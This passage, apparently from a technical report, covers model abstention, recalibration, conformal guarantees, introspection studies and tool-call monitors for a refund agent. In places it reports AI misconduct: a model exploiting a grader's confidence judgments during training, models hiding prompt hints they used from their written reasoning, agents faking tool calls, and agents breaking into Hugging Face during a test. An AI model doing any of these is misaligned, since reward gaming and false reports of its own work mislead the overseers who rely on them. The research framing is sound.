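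Moon tested models with 3 to 32 billion weights only on short factual questions, so the results may not hold for the best current models. On a set of SimpleQA questions, none of Moon's four finished models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. Larger models can still apply a threshold badly. In a study Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions although the stated threshold was only 10 per cent.

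#### Payoffs, confidence and norms

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that told the model to state its confidence, gave it five principles such as truthfulness and humility, and listed the payoffs: 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 only if p exceeds 0.7. The payoffs therefore set a threshold of 0.7 without the number appearing in the prompt.

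The researchers tested the prompt on PopQA and required a guess after every abstention. They could then count how many likely errors the model had withheld and how many correct answers it had given. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

| Prompt or method | Coverage | Share of answers wrong | Errors withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
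| "Say 'I don't know' when uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The plain instruction to say "I don't know" prevented most errors but also eliminated more than half of the correct answers. With it, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2 per cent of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70 per cent. Because the effect varies so much between models, a developer has to test the instruction on the model in use.

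Averaged over the three models, I-CALM separated errors from correct answers better than the best alternative with the same coverage, though for GPT-5 mini a simple cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better. Zong and colleagues found that the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect of the three instructions. This could fit with the flat abstention rates in the threshold study if, as Moon suggests, whether the prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward.

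GPT-5 mini did not follow the implied threshold either. Only about 64 per cent of its answers were right, which is below the 70 per cent threshold. Under the announced payoffs, it earned about 0.34 per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer who controls the training can build the rule into the rewards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection did this for its open model Beam. Reflection used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training adjusts it towards those with higher rewards. A correct answer received a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so the confidence threshold was 0.5.

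This kind of training compares several replies to the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. It cannot teach abstention if no reply in the group abstains, and Beam rarely abstained at first. Reflection therefore began with worked examples, two thirds of which were abstentions. To choose the examples, Reflection sampled an earlier version of Beam 16 times per question at each of six reasoning settings. Questions that this version never got right became examples of abstention, and questions that it never got wrong became examples of correct answers. For the main training, Reflection discarded every question on which all the replies earned the same reward.

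An earlier scheme had five reward levels, which also distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. Reflection dropped it because a grading model inferred confidence from a reply's wording, and Beam learned to exploit this.

In tests on new questions, confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions that Beam already knew stayed about the same. The training also reduced the harm from long reasoning. Of the questions on which Beam abstained at its low reasoning setting, it answered 41 per cent wrongly at the high setting before training and 12 per cent afterwards. These are the company's own results, and they cover only one threshold, so they do not show whether Beam would become more cautious if a shop asked for a threshold of 0.9.

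#### Training with several thresholds

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-14B to adjust to the stated threshold, t. A correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. They trained the model with thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85.

Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points in a control whose rewards ignored the stated threshold, so matching the rewards to the threshold had not made the model more responsive to it. One possible reason is that when every reply in a group is an answer, correct replies earn exactly 1 point more than wrong ones whatever the threshold t is, so comparing rewards within the group cancels out the threshold. Unlike Beam's training, these runs did not begin with examples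 of abstention. The results also varied a lot between three repetitions of each run, so they do not show that reinforcement learning cannot work.

Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but its decisions often differed from those of the rule used to produce its training examples. Both versions were fragile, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions answered at 0.75 from 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent in the first version, and to a similar level in the second. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which did better than always abstaining at 0.75, a threshold it had not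 been trained on.

#### Training without correct answers

Training of this kind usually requires a list of correct answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used the model's own probabilities instead. If a model's answer consists of m words or fragments, and p₁ to pₘ are the probabilities that the model gave them as it wrote, the signal is their average logarithm:

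s = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ)/m.

They ranked the training questions by s, replaced the lowest-ranked answers with "I'm not sure", left the other answers unchanged, and trained the model on the result. For comparison, they trained a second copy to abstain on the questions the model had answered incorrectly.

Across six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the paper reports no detected difference between the two methods at roughly equal coverage. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the hallucination rate (the share of given answers that were wrong) was 44.5 per cent for the original model, 14.9 per cent after training with correct answers and 16.4 per cent after training without them. This does not prove that the methods are equally good, and the copy of Llama trained without correct answers answered only 38 per cent of the questions.

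The signal cannot flag a confident error, and the training teaches the model to repeat it. Asaria and colleagues report such errors on 36 per cent of all questions. That figure must come from a setting with much higher coverage, because fewer than a tenth of all questions got wrong answers in the main comparison. The signal's failure to flag confident errors matches the earlier finding about associated errors, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace.

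#### What the model gives up

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measures the downsides of training models to abstain. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, which models answer using a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. Of these, 300 are about things added to the game later, such as copper horse armour. A model passes such a question only if it says it lacks the information. Qwen3 32B failed by saying that the armour did not exist and so gave no protection.

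One model trained to abstain, Trust-Align 3B, passed 89.3 per cent of these questions, compared with 35.7 per cent for the model it came from. But it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the 700 questions answerable from the wiki. Two other models trained to abstain showed the same pattern. Thakur and colleagues plotted how often each model abstained correctly against how often it attempted answerable questions. The three trained models lay on or near the best trade-off between these rates that ordinary models achieved. Training had made them more cautious, but not clearly better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

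On the benchmark's unanswerable questions, models correctly abstained an average of 17.1 per cent of the time without the wiki and 56.4 per cent after one search. When they could request two further searches, the figure fell to 46.4 per cent, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed, from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B abstained correctly after one search, then found a passage about a similar creature and used it to answer. The experiment does not isolate the cause of the fall, because the models that searched again also saw a different prompt. A developer should still test abstention with the number of lookups the agent will have in use.

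### Deciding outside the model

Since models apply thresholds unreliably, a developer can leave the comparison to ordinary software. The model always produces an answer, and the software decides whether the customer sees it. This requires a score, such as P(True), and a way to convert the score into a probability. The conversion, called recalibration, has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer all of them.
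2. Record the score of each answer and whether the answer was correct.
3. Fit a curve that gives the share of correct answers at each score. One method uses an S-shaped curve, and another uses whichever curve fits best among those that never fall as the score rises.
4. In use, show an answer only if the curve gives its score a value above t.

Suppose 100 answers had a P(True) of about 0.95 and 70 of them were correct. The recalibrated value is then 0.70, so at a threshold of 0.75 the software withholds such answers, even though their raw score is above the threshold.

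With this method, coverage can never rise when the threshold does, which the prompts did not achieve. On Moon's questions, the software showed 46 per cent of answers at t = 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9, whereas models with the "I abstain" line answered 7 to 9 per cent at every threshold. The software scored clearly higher at 0.5, but at the stricter thresholds both methods scored close to constant abstention. The comparison gives the software an advantage, because Moon fitted the curve on questions from the same test (though never on the question being decided). The curve also needs enough data. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, a curve fitted on 100 questions did worse than constant abstention, and one fitted on 200 did better.

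Recalibration usually keeps the scores in the same order. When it does, and a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one, the system cannot show the correct answer and withhold the wrong one. The developer needs a better score to do that. Terven and colleagues obtained one by training a second copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the first copy's answers were correct. They compared this selector with their other methods on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, which contains questions people had typed into a search engine. They measured performance with their own rewards, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, so a model that always abstains gets 0.

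| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Share of answers wrong, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Raw P(True) | 71% | 36% | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 20% | 23% | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Selector, recalibrated | 31% | 15% | 0.04 | −0.01 |

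On TriviaQA, the selector gave more answers than recalibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. Its three training runs took under two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the 12 runs of reinforcement learning.

#### When the questions change

The researchers reused the curves fitted on TriviaQA for NQ-Open, where no method in the table beat always abstaining. This was partly because the grading required an exact match and rejected some valid answers. After a partial check by hand, the selector's score was too close to 0 to show whether it helped.

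Moon found a clearer failure when a curve fitted on TriviaQA was applied to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75. The software showed 29 per cent of the answers and scored below both constant abstention and the "I abstain" line, which needs no calibration data. With a curve fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the software was too cautious but still beat the line at t = 0.5. This is probably because the same P(True) goes with fewer correct answers when the subjects are obscure, in which case a developer who calibrates on easy questions will show too many wrong answers to hard ones.

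#### Conformal abstention

Recalibration offers no guarantee, even when the questions stay the same, because the fitted curve may be wrong. Conformal abstention offers a guarantee by using a count instead of the curve. Suppose the developer has 999 questions with known answers and wants at most a 5 per cent chance that the agent gives the next customer a wrong answer.

1. The model answers all 999 questions, and the software scores each answer.
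2. The developer lists the scores of the wrong answers, starting with the highest.
3. The 50th score on the list becomes the cut-off, and the agent shows only answers that score higher.

We can see why this works by giving each question a danger score, equal to the answer's score if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The agent gives a wrong answer to the new question only if that question's danger score exceeds the cut-off, which would put it among the 50 highest of all 1,000 danger scores. If the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 questions is equally likely, it is equally likely to have any rank when the questions are sorted by danger score. The probability that it is in the top 50 is therefore at most 50/1,000, or 5 per cent.

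The proof does not require the score to be any good. With a poor score, the cut-off is high and the agent abstains often, but the limit on errors still holds.

The guarantee, as Terven and colleagues note, limits the probability of a wrong answer over all questions, including those on which the agent abstains, which differs from the error rate among the answers it gives. If the agent answers only 10 per cent of questions, a limit of 5 per cent allows half its answers to be wrong. The limit is also an average over all kinds of question, so the agent could make most of its errors on questions about one payment method.

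Exchangeability formalizes the requirement that test cases resemble those in use. It fails if the developer calibrates on trivia and customers ask about obscure products, or if, after calibration, the shop adds a payment method with more rejected refunds. A mismatch like that between TriviaQA and PopQA would remove the guarantee, and the developer could not detect this from the calibration data. The developer therefore has to calibrate on questions from the agent's real traffic and recalibrate when that traffic changes.

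### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a developer has set the threshold, tested the agent on new questions, and found no errors in 300 answers. The true error rate could still be above 0. If it is e, and the answers are independent, the probability of 300 correct answers in a row is

(1 − e)³⁰⁰.

For e = 1 per cent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. An agent with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time, so the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If n answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at this confidence level is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 answers without an error. A single error in 300 answers raises the limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

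The calculation counts only answers, so an agent that answers 30 per cent of the time needs 1,000 questions to produce 300 of them. It also assumes that the answers are independent. A hundred questions in three wordings each are not 300 independent tests, because a model that has learned something false will probably repeat it in every wording. The limit does not apply if the developer used the same 300 answers to choose the threshold, because the developer would have chosen a different threshold if this one had let an error through.

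Grading errors also matter at this level. Moon's main grading model agreed with hand-checked labels on 97 per cent of a random sample of replies. That is accurate enough to compare methods whose results differ by tens of percentage points, but a grader that misgrades 3 replies in 100 cannot establish an error rate of 1 in 100. Three hundred short answers are few enough to check by hand instead.

The limit is an average over all the answers in the test. If 280 of the 300 were easy and only 20 had scores just above the threshold, then based on those 20 alone, the error rate near the threshold could be as high as about 14 per cent. To find out whether the agent stops answering at the right point, a developer has to collect more questions that it barely decides to answer.

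## Judging what an agent's reports about its own knowledge can prove

Asking an agent what it knows is quicker than testing it against a list of correct answers. The agent might reply "I know that the refund has gone through" or "I don't know". The strength of such a reply as evidence depends on how often the agent gives it when it knows the answer and how often it gives the same reply when it does not know.

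Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 per cent of the questions it receives. It says "I know" in 95 per cent of the cases where it knows the answer and in 60 per cent of those where it does not. Out of 1,000 questions, we can expect these results:

| | Says "I know" | Says "I don't know" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Does not know it | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 845 | 155 | 1,000 |

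By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model knows the answer, given that it says so, is

(0.95 × 0.70)/(0.95 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.665/0.845 ≈ 0.79.

The report "I know" raises the probability that the model knows only from 70 to 79 per cent, because the model also says "I know" in most cases where it is ignorant. "I don't know" is more informative, since it lowers the probability to 35/155, or about 23 per cent.

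The model's saying "I know" would make it 95 per cent likely that it knows the answer only if it said so in no more than about 12 per cent of the cases where it does not know. The probability also depends on how hard the questions are. If customers asked harder ones, so that the model knew only 30 per cent of the answers, the same two rates would give just a 40 per cent chance that it knows the answer when it says "I know".

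### Useful reports without introspection

This calculation does not depend on how the model produces its reports. A model might say "I know" whenever a question mentions someone famous and "I don't know" whenever the name is obscure. Its reports would correlate with its knowledge, but anyone could produce the same reports from the question alone.

Calibrated confidence does not require introspection either. If a model gets 90 per cent of capitals and 40 per cent of birthdays right, it can be perfectly calibrated by stating 90 per cent for every capital and 40 per cent for every birthday. An outsider with a record of past results could set the same confidence levels. Software that shows only answers with at least 75 per cent confidence would show the capitals and withhold the birthdays, which is better than showing everything. But these confidence levels would not help to separate the birthdays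 the model knows from those it doesn't.

Whether a report comes from the model's own state matters more when circumstances change. If a developer teaches the model an obscure person's birthday, a report based on the model's state should change from "I don't know" to "I know", but one based on the obscurity of the name will stay the same.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They argue that it was most plausibly imitating human reports from its training text.

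Gemini correctly judged that its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was low, and this has been accepted as an example of minimal introspection. Gemini inferred this from the consistency of its own replies, so the temperature did influence the report, but through text that anyone could read. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model can infer the temperature from the same prompt and text at least as accurately as the model that wrote the text. Such a report can therefore be correct and caused by the temperature without being evidence that the model has privileged access to its own state.

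Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard by requiring both privileged access and second-order computation for introspection in the strong sense. First-order computation deals with the task, such as finding the capital of Australia. Second-order computation deals with the model's own processing, such as whether it guessed the answer. Using hidden states is not enough, since every layer of a model does that. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state become too large. Its reports could be reliable even though nothing in the program represents that state as one of its own.

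### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define introspection as gaining knowledge from internal states and not from training data. They trained a model, M1, to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as a reply's second character. They trained another model, M2, on the same facts about M1's behaviour, then had both predict M1's replies to new prompts.

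In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. When they changed a model's behaviour, it predicted the new behaviour, which a memorised description of the old behaviour would not explain. However, the method worked only on simple tasks that were similar enough to the training examples.

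M1 could succeed by simulating itself, working out internally what it was going to reply and then reading off the second character. Singh and colleagues point out that this would be privileged access without second-order computation, because the model would be reading a property of its reply without representing how it produced that reply.

M1 may also have an advantage simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles M2. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by including nearly identical models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights and gave them no extra training.

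For pairs of sentences S₁ and S₂, of which only one was grammatical, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the sentences:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked each model which sentence was better, and measured its preference for the answer "1" or "2" in the same way. For every pair of models A and B, they calculated how well A's prompted preferences correlated with B's direct preferences. If A could introspect, its prompted preferences should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of a near-copy.

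The researchers found no such advantage. On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models differed enough to be informative, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. After adjusting for similarity, the researchers found that models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. Four sets of 1,000 questions about which word should come next showed the same pattern. The models usually judged grammar correctly when asked, so the results were not simply due to misunderstood prompts.

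This is a null result, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently. It also concerns the probabilities a model gives to sentences, not whether the model knows a fact. But it shows that a model can answer questions about a subject well without using the information that guides its ordinary output.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reach a more favourable conclusion without giving the models extra training. In one of their four tasks, a model must predict a particular word of its reply without first writing the reply or reasoning about it. In another, it must identify which of several similar prompts produced a reply. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

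GPT-5.2 also had to predict how it would judge ethical dilemmas after reasoning step by step. Its predictions were closer to its eventual judgements than its immediate answers were, so it was not just reporting its first inclination. More cautious predictions could also produce this result, because the measure of distance heavily penalises probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' experiment because the outside models had no training on the target's behaviour. If every model predicted that all the others would answer as it does, each would be most accurate about itself. Unlike Song and colleagues, Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity, and their paper is inconsistent about whether they tested ten models or eleven.

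#### Predictions that need only the input

Other researchers computed labels from a model's activations and asked the model to predict the labels for new text. Singh and colleagues re-examined two of these studies. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B learned from examples in its prompt to predict labels for sentences about moral conduct. Singh and colleagues found that when the labels followed the main pattern of variation in the activations, a simple classifier using only the input words could predict them at least as well as Llama did. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

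The second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, comes closer to the question of what a model knows. The prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for instance by implying that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations represented the learned answer and the false one. Singh and colleagues' classifier received only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

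| Answer whose strength was to be predicted | Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% |
| Learned | Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |
| False | Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% |
| False | Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% |

The table shows that the task can be done this accurately without access to the models' activations. The models may still have used their activations, but their accuracy is no evidence that they did. The table does not show whether the classifier or the models learn better, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the models had only 30 in their prompts.

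### Detecting altered activations

Altering the activations directly avoids this problem, because the input contains no clue to the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. He added the difference to the model's activations while it read a message saying that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asking whether it noticed one. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

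With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of false reports is then probably below 3 per cent. If half of all trials contain an injection, the probability of an injection given a report is at least 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03), or 87 per cent. If the model reports nothing, the probability is still about 44 per cent.

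In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it did not belong, without asking the model to look for anything. The model later called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It therefore seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

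Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. The state must not influence the report through the model's written output. The model must also represent the state internally before reporting it, not just translate it into words. He says he has only indirect evidence for such a representation, and he stresses that failures of introspection remain the norm.

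Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were always true together, so the model could have been detecting either. They added trials in which they left the activations unaltered but gave the model a misleading prompt, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" a given concept. They could not test Anthropic's models this way, but two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, showed the same pattern as in Lindsey's trials. Both also reported injected thoughts when given only a misleading prompt. The table shows how often three other models reported an injected thought when the only alternative was to report nothing.

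| Model | Nothing altered | Activations altered | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma never raised a false alarm in ordinary trials, but it reported an injection over four times as often after a misleading prompt as after a real injection.

The models did not reliably distinguish altered activations from misleading prompts, even when "prompt manipulation" was one of the options. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B classified altered activations as an injection in 40 per cent of trials and as prompt manipulation in 38 per cent. Its reports contained some information, since it reported an injection in only 17 per cent of trials with a misleading prompt. With the wording used for the main results, it performed close to chance.

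A defender of introspection can reply that a misleading prompt also changes the activations, and that a model could notice an unusual state without knowing its cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might be unable to tell where a state came from. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that models cannot introspect.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports the affirmative reading. It kept the visible text the same, altered hidden states at different positions, and identified internal components that influence whether the model reports an alteration and which position it names. This is good evidence that hidden states can affect the model's reports without going through the text. It is weaker evidence of second-order computation, because a mechanism that reacted to unusually large numbers at a given position could produce the same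 reports.

### How training changes what reports track

A state can affect a model's behaviour without affecting its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed what a model did, and a probe could detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet the model did not report pain more often than in matched control trials, except in one case, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. After training, it named the state without error. Training can therefore produce accurate reports where there were none, but their accuracy alone does not show what the model has learned to rely on to make them.

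Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports that became accurate without training on reports. They taught Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 characters with hidden preferences. When the model chose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, it had to weigh five attributes, such as noise and price. The training examples contained only the choices, and the researchers picked the weights at random so that the model could not guess them from common sense. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute.

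Early in training, the model's choices correlated well with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Someone who tested only the choices would have seen a modest improvement and missed the much larger change in the reports.

Removing parts of what the model had learned showed that information about the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words could then use it. Among 64 models that all chose well, they then compared the 32 that reported accurately with the 32 that did not. For each model, they measured how similar the components behind its choices were to those behind its reports, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. The average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for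 the others.

This is evidence that the accurate reports and the choices had a common cause. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method cannot show whether a particular model's reports are introspective. Atkinson and colleagues also allow for a "correct confabulator", which reports accurately through an unrelated mechanism.

Singh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make similar choices and then to report its weights accurately. The second round raised the correlation between its reports and its choices from 0.54 to 0.74 on characters that the round had not included. Plunkett and colleagues note that the first round may have stored facts about the preferences, which the model then retrieves when asked, without observing how it decides.

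Training on reports can also produce what *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls causal bypass, where the model gives the right reports without basing them on the internal signal they describe. In that paper, ordinary training on examples led to this problem, and altering the signal during training fixed it.

A shop could cause a bypass by training its agent to say "I don't know" on questions it had answered wrongly. If most of those questions were about foreign banks, the agent might learn to say it whenever a customer mentioned a foreign bank. Suppose the training meant that the model in the Bayesian example claimed to know only 10 per cent of the answers it didn't know, down from 60 per cent. When it said "I know", there would then be a 96 per cent chance that it did. But if the improvement was limited to the topics in the training data,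 the probability on other topics would still be 79 per cent. And if the developer later gave the agent the missing information about foreign banks, it might still say "I don't know".

### Why introspection would not establish axiom 5

Axiom 5 requires an agent to recognise every case in which it lacks knowledge. A model that detects one injected concept in five has some access to its state but misses most cases. Most of these experiments also test access to things like concepts, future words or preferences, rather than ignorance. A model could report these well and still be unable to recognise that it has never learned someone's birthday.

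If knowledge requires truth, a model could have perfect access to its own state and still violate axiom 5. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia might correctly report that it is about to answer "Sydney", that it is confident, and that it is recalling rather than guessing. None of this would show that the answer is wrong, so the model would not know that it lacks knowledge, as in Stalnaker's account of false belief.

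Conversely, an agent does not need privileged access to recognise its ignorance. It may notice, as an outsider could, that a name is obscure or that the conversation does not give a refund's final status. The result of the two-by-two test depends only on whether the reports are accurate, whatever produces them. The sceptical findings are therefore not evidence against axiom 5, and the affirmative ones do not establish it.

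### Why a report cannot confirm its own reliability

Suppose a checker doubts an agent's reports and asks how reliable they are, and the agent replies that it is right 95 per cent of the time when it says "I know". This reply is another self-report, so the checker needs a reason to trust it other than the agent's word. In Bayesian terms, the reply is evidence of reliability only if agents with reliable reports give it more often than agents with unreliable ones. If both kinds give it equally often, the checker's confidence should not change. To find out whether they differ, the checker has to measure the reliability of some agents' reports by some means other than asking them.

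The circular reasoning is harder to notice when the agent keeps a record. An agent might answer 100 questions, say "I know" each time, and then mark each answer as correct on the grounds that it knows the answer. Its record would show 100 correct reports out of 100 even if half the answers were wrong.

Asking "Do you know that you know?" does not help either, because a procedure that wrongly answers "yes" about Kp may well wrongly answer "yes" about KKp. Repeating the question in a new conversation tests only whether the agent answers consistently.

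An agent's explanation of how it knows something is no more independent as evidence than its claim to know it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer into a prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. If the agent cites a source that the checker can look up, the source provides independent evidence.

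### Checks that do not depend on the report

To break the circle, the checker must establish what the agent knows without asking it. The two-by-two test does this for facts learned in training. It measures how often the agent says "I know" when it knows and when it does not, and the checker can put those rates into Bayes' theorem. In the example above, the model could say "I know" in no more than about 12 per cent of the cases where it was ignorant. To establish this with 95 per cent confidence, the checker needs at least 25 independent questions that the model cannot answer, and the model must not say "I know" in response to any of them.

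As with recalibration, the checker should measure the rates again whenever the questions, the model or its instructions change, and especially after training on self-reports. The checker should also include some questions with misleading prompts, such as a customer's remark that the agent surely knows the answer, to see whether the rates change.

If these measurements are good, the checker may use the agent's reports as evidence even if they involve no introspection. To claim that the reports give special insight into the model, the checker should also test whether another model, or a simple rule based on the names in the question, could predict the same successes and failures. If either could, the reports add little to what an outsider could already tell.

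Changing what the agent knows is a more direct test of whether its reports depend on its knowledge. For a refund, the checker can run the same conversation twice, once with the status "accepted" and once with a final status of "succeeded". The agent should say it doesn't know whether the refund has gone through when it sees only "accepted", and that it does know when it sees "succeeded". Rewording the customer's question should make no difference. For a fact learned in training, a developer could train the model on the fact, but not on the report itself, and see whether "I don't know" becomes "I know".

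Examining the model's internals can add to this evidence. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether a feature that supposedly represents abnormal processing responds to different kinds of abnormality, and whether the model also uses it for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. They also recommend testing the feature separately from its likely trigger. If it might be reacting only to large numbers in a hidden state, researchers can test it on large numbers without an intervention and on an intervention without large numbers.

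## Checking knowledge requirements from the agent's tool-call record

The software that runs an agent records every tool call and result, and a separate program, called a monitor, can read this record while the agent works. The record doesn't directly show whether Kp is true, but a developer can replace "the agent knows p" with a condition on the record that guarantees p. For example, the developer could let the refund agent say that a refund is complete only after a status check for that refund has returned "succeeded", with no later event that could reverse the refund. No such condition matches K in every deployment, but one can work in a particular deployment if certain assumptions hold there.

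### The rule and its assumptions

Let complete(r) be true when the agent tells the customer that refund r is complete. Let ok(r) be true when a status check for r returns "succeeded", and rev(r) when the record gains an event that could reverse r, such as a notice that the customer's bank has sent the money back. The rule also needs an operator for the past. The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true if ψ was true at some moment up to now and φ has been true at every moment after that. If E(r) stands for ¬rev(r) S ok(r), the rule is:

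□(complete(r) → E(r)).

E(r) guarantees that the customer's refund has gone through under four assumptions:

- **Accuracy:** whenever the service returns "succeeded" for a refund, that refund has gone through at that moment.
- **Identity:** the refund in the status check is the one the customer means.
- **Visibility:** any event that reverses a refund enters the record before the agent's next message.
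- **Authenticity:** the results in the record are the tools' real replies.

Suppose E(r) is true when the agent replies. Authenticity and accuracy imply that the refund had gone through when the check returned. If anything had reversed it since, the record would contain that event and E(r) would be false. The refund is therefore still complete, and identity implies that it is the customer's.

If the agent's local state includes these entries, E(r) is true in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, so the agent knows p. The agent can also see when an entry is missing, so the introspection axioms cause no difficulty for E(r).

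Agents sometimes fake tool calls, so a monitor should take results directly from the tools, not from text that the model could have written. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR of agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

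### Where the rule and knowledge come apart

| Case | Does the rule permit "yes"? | Does the agent know that the refund has gone through? |
|---|---|---|
| The status tool returned yesterday's saved copy, and the bank has since sent the money back | Yes | No |
| The tool returned the status of a different refund by mistake | Yes | No |
| The check returned "succeeded", but the software has deleted the reply from the agent's context | Yes | No |
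| The service sent a reliable notice of success, and the agent never ran a check | No | Yes |
| The service always reports rejections within a day, and three days have passed without a report | No | Yes |

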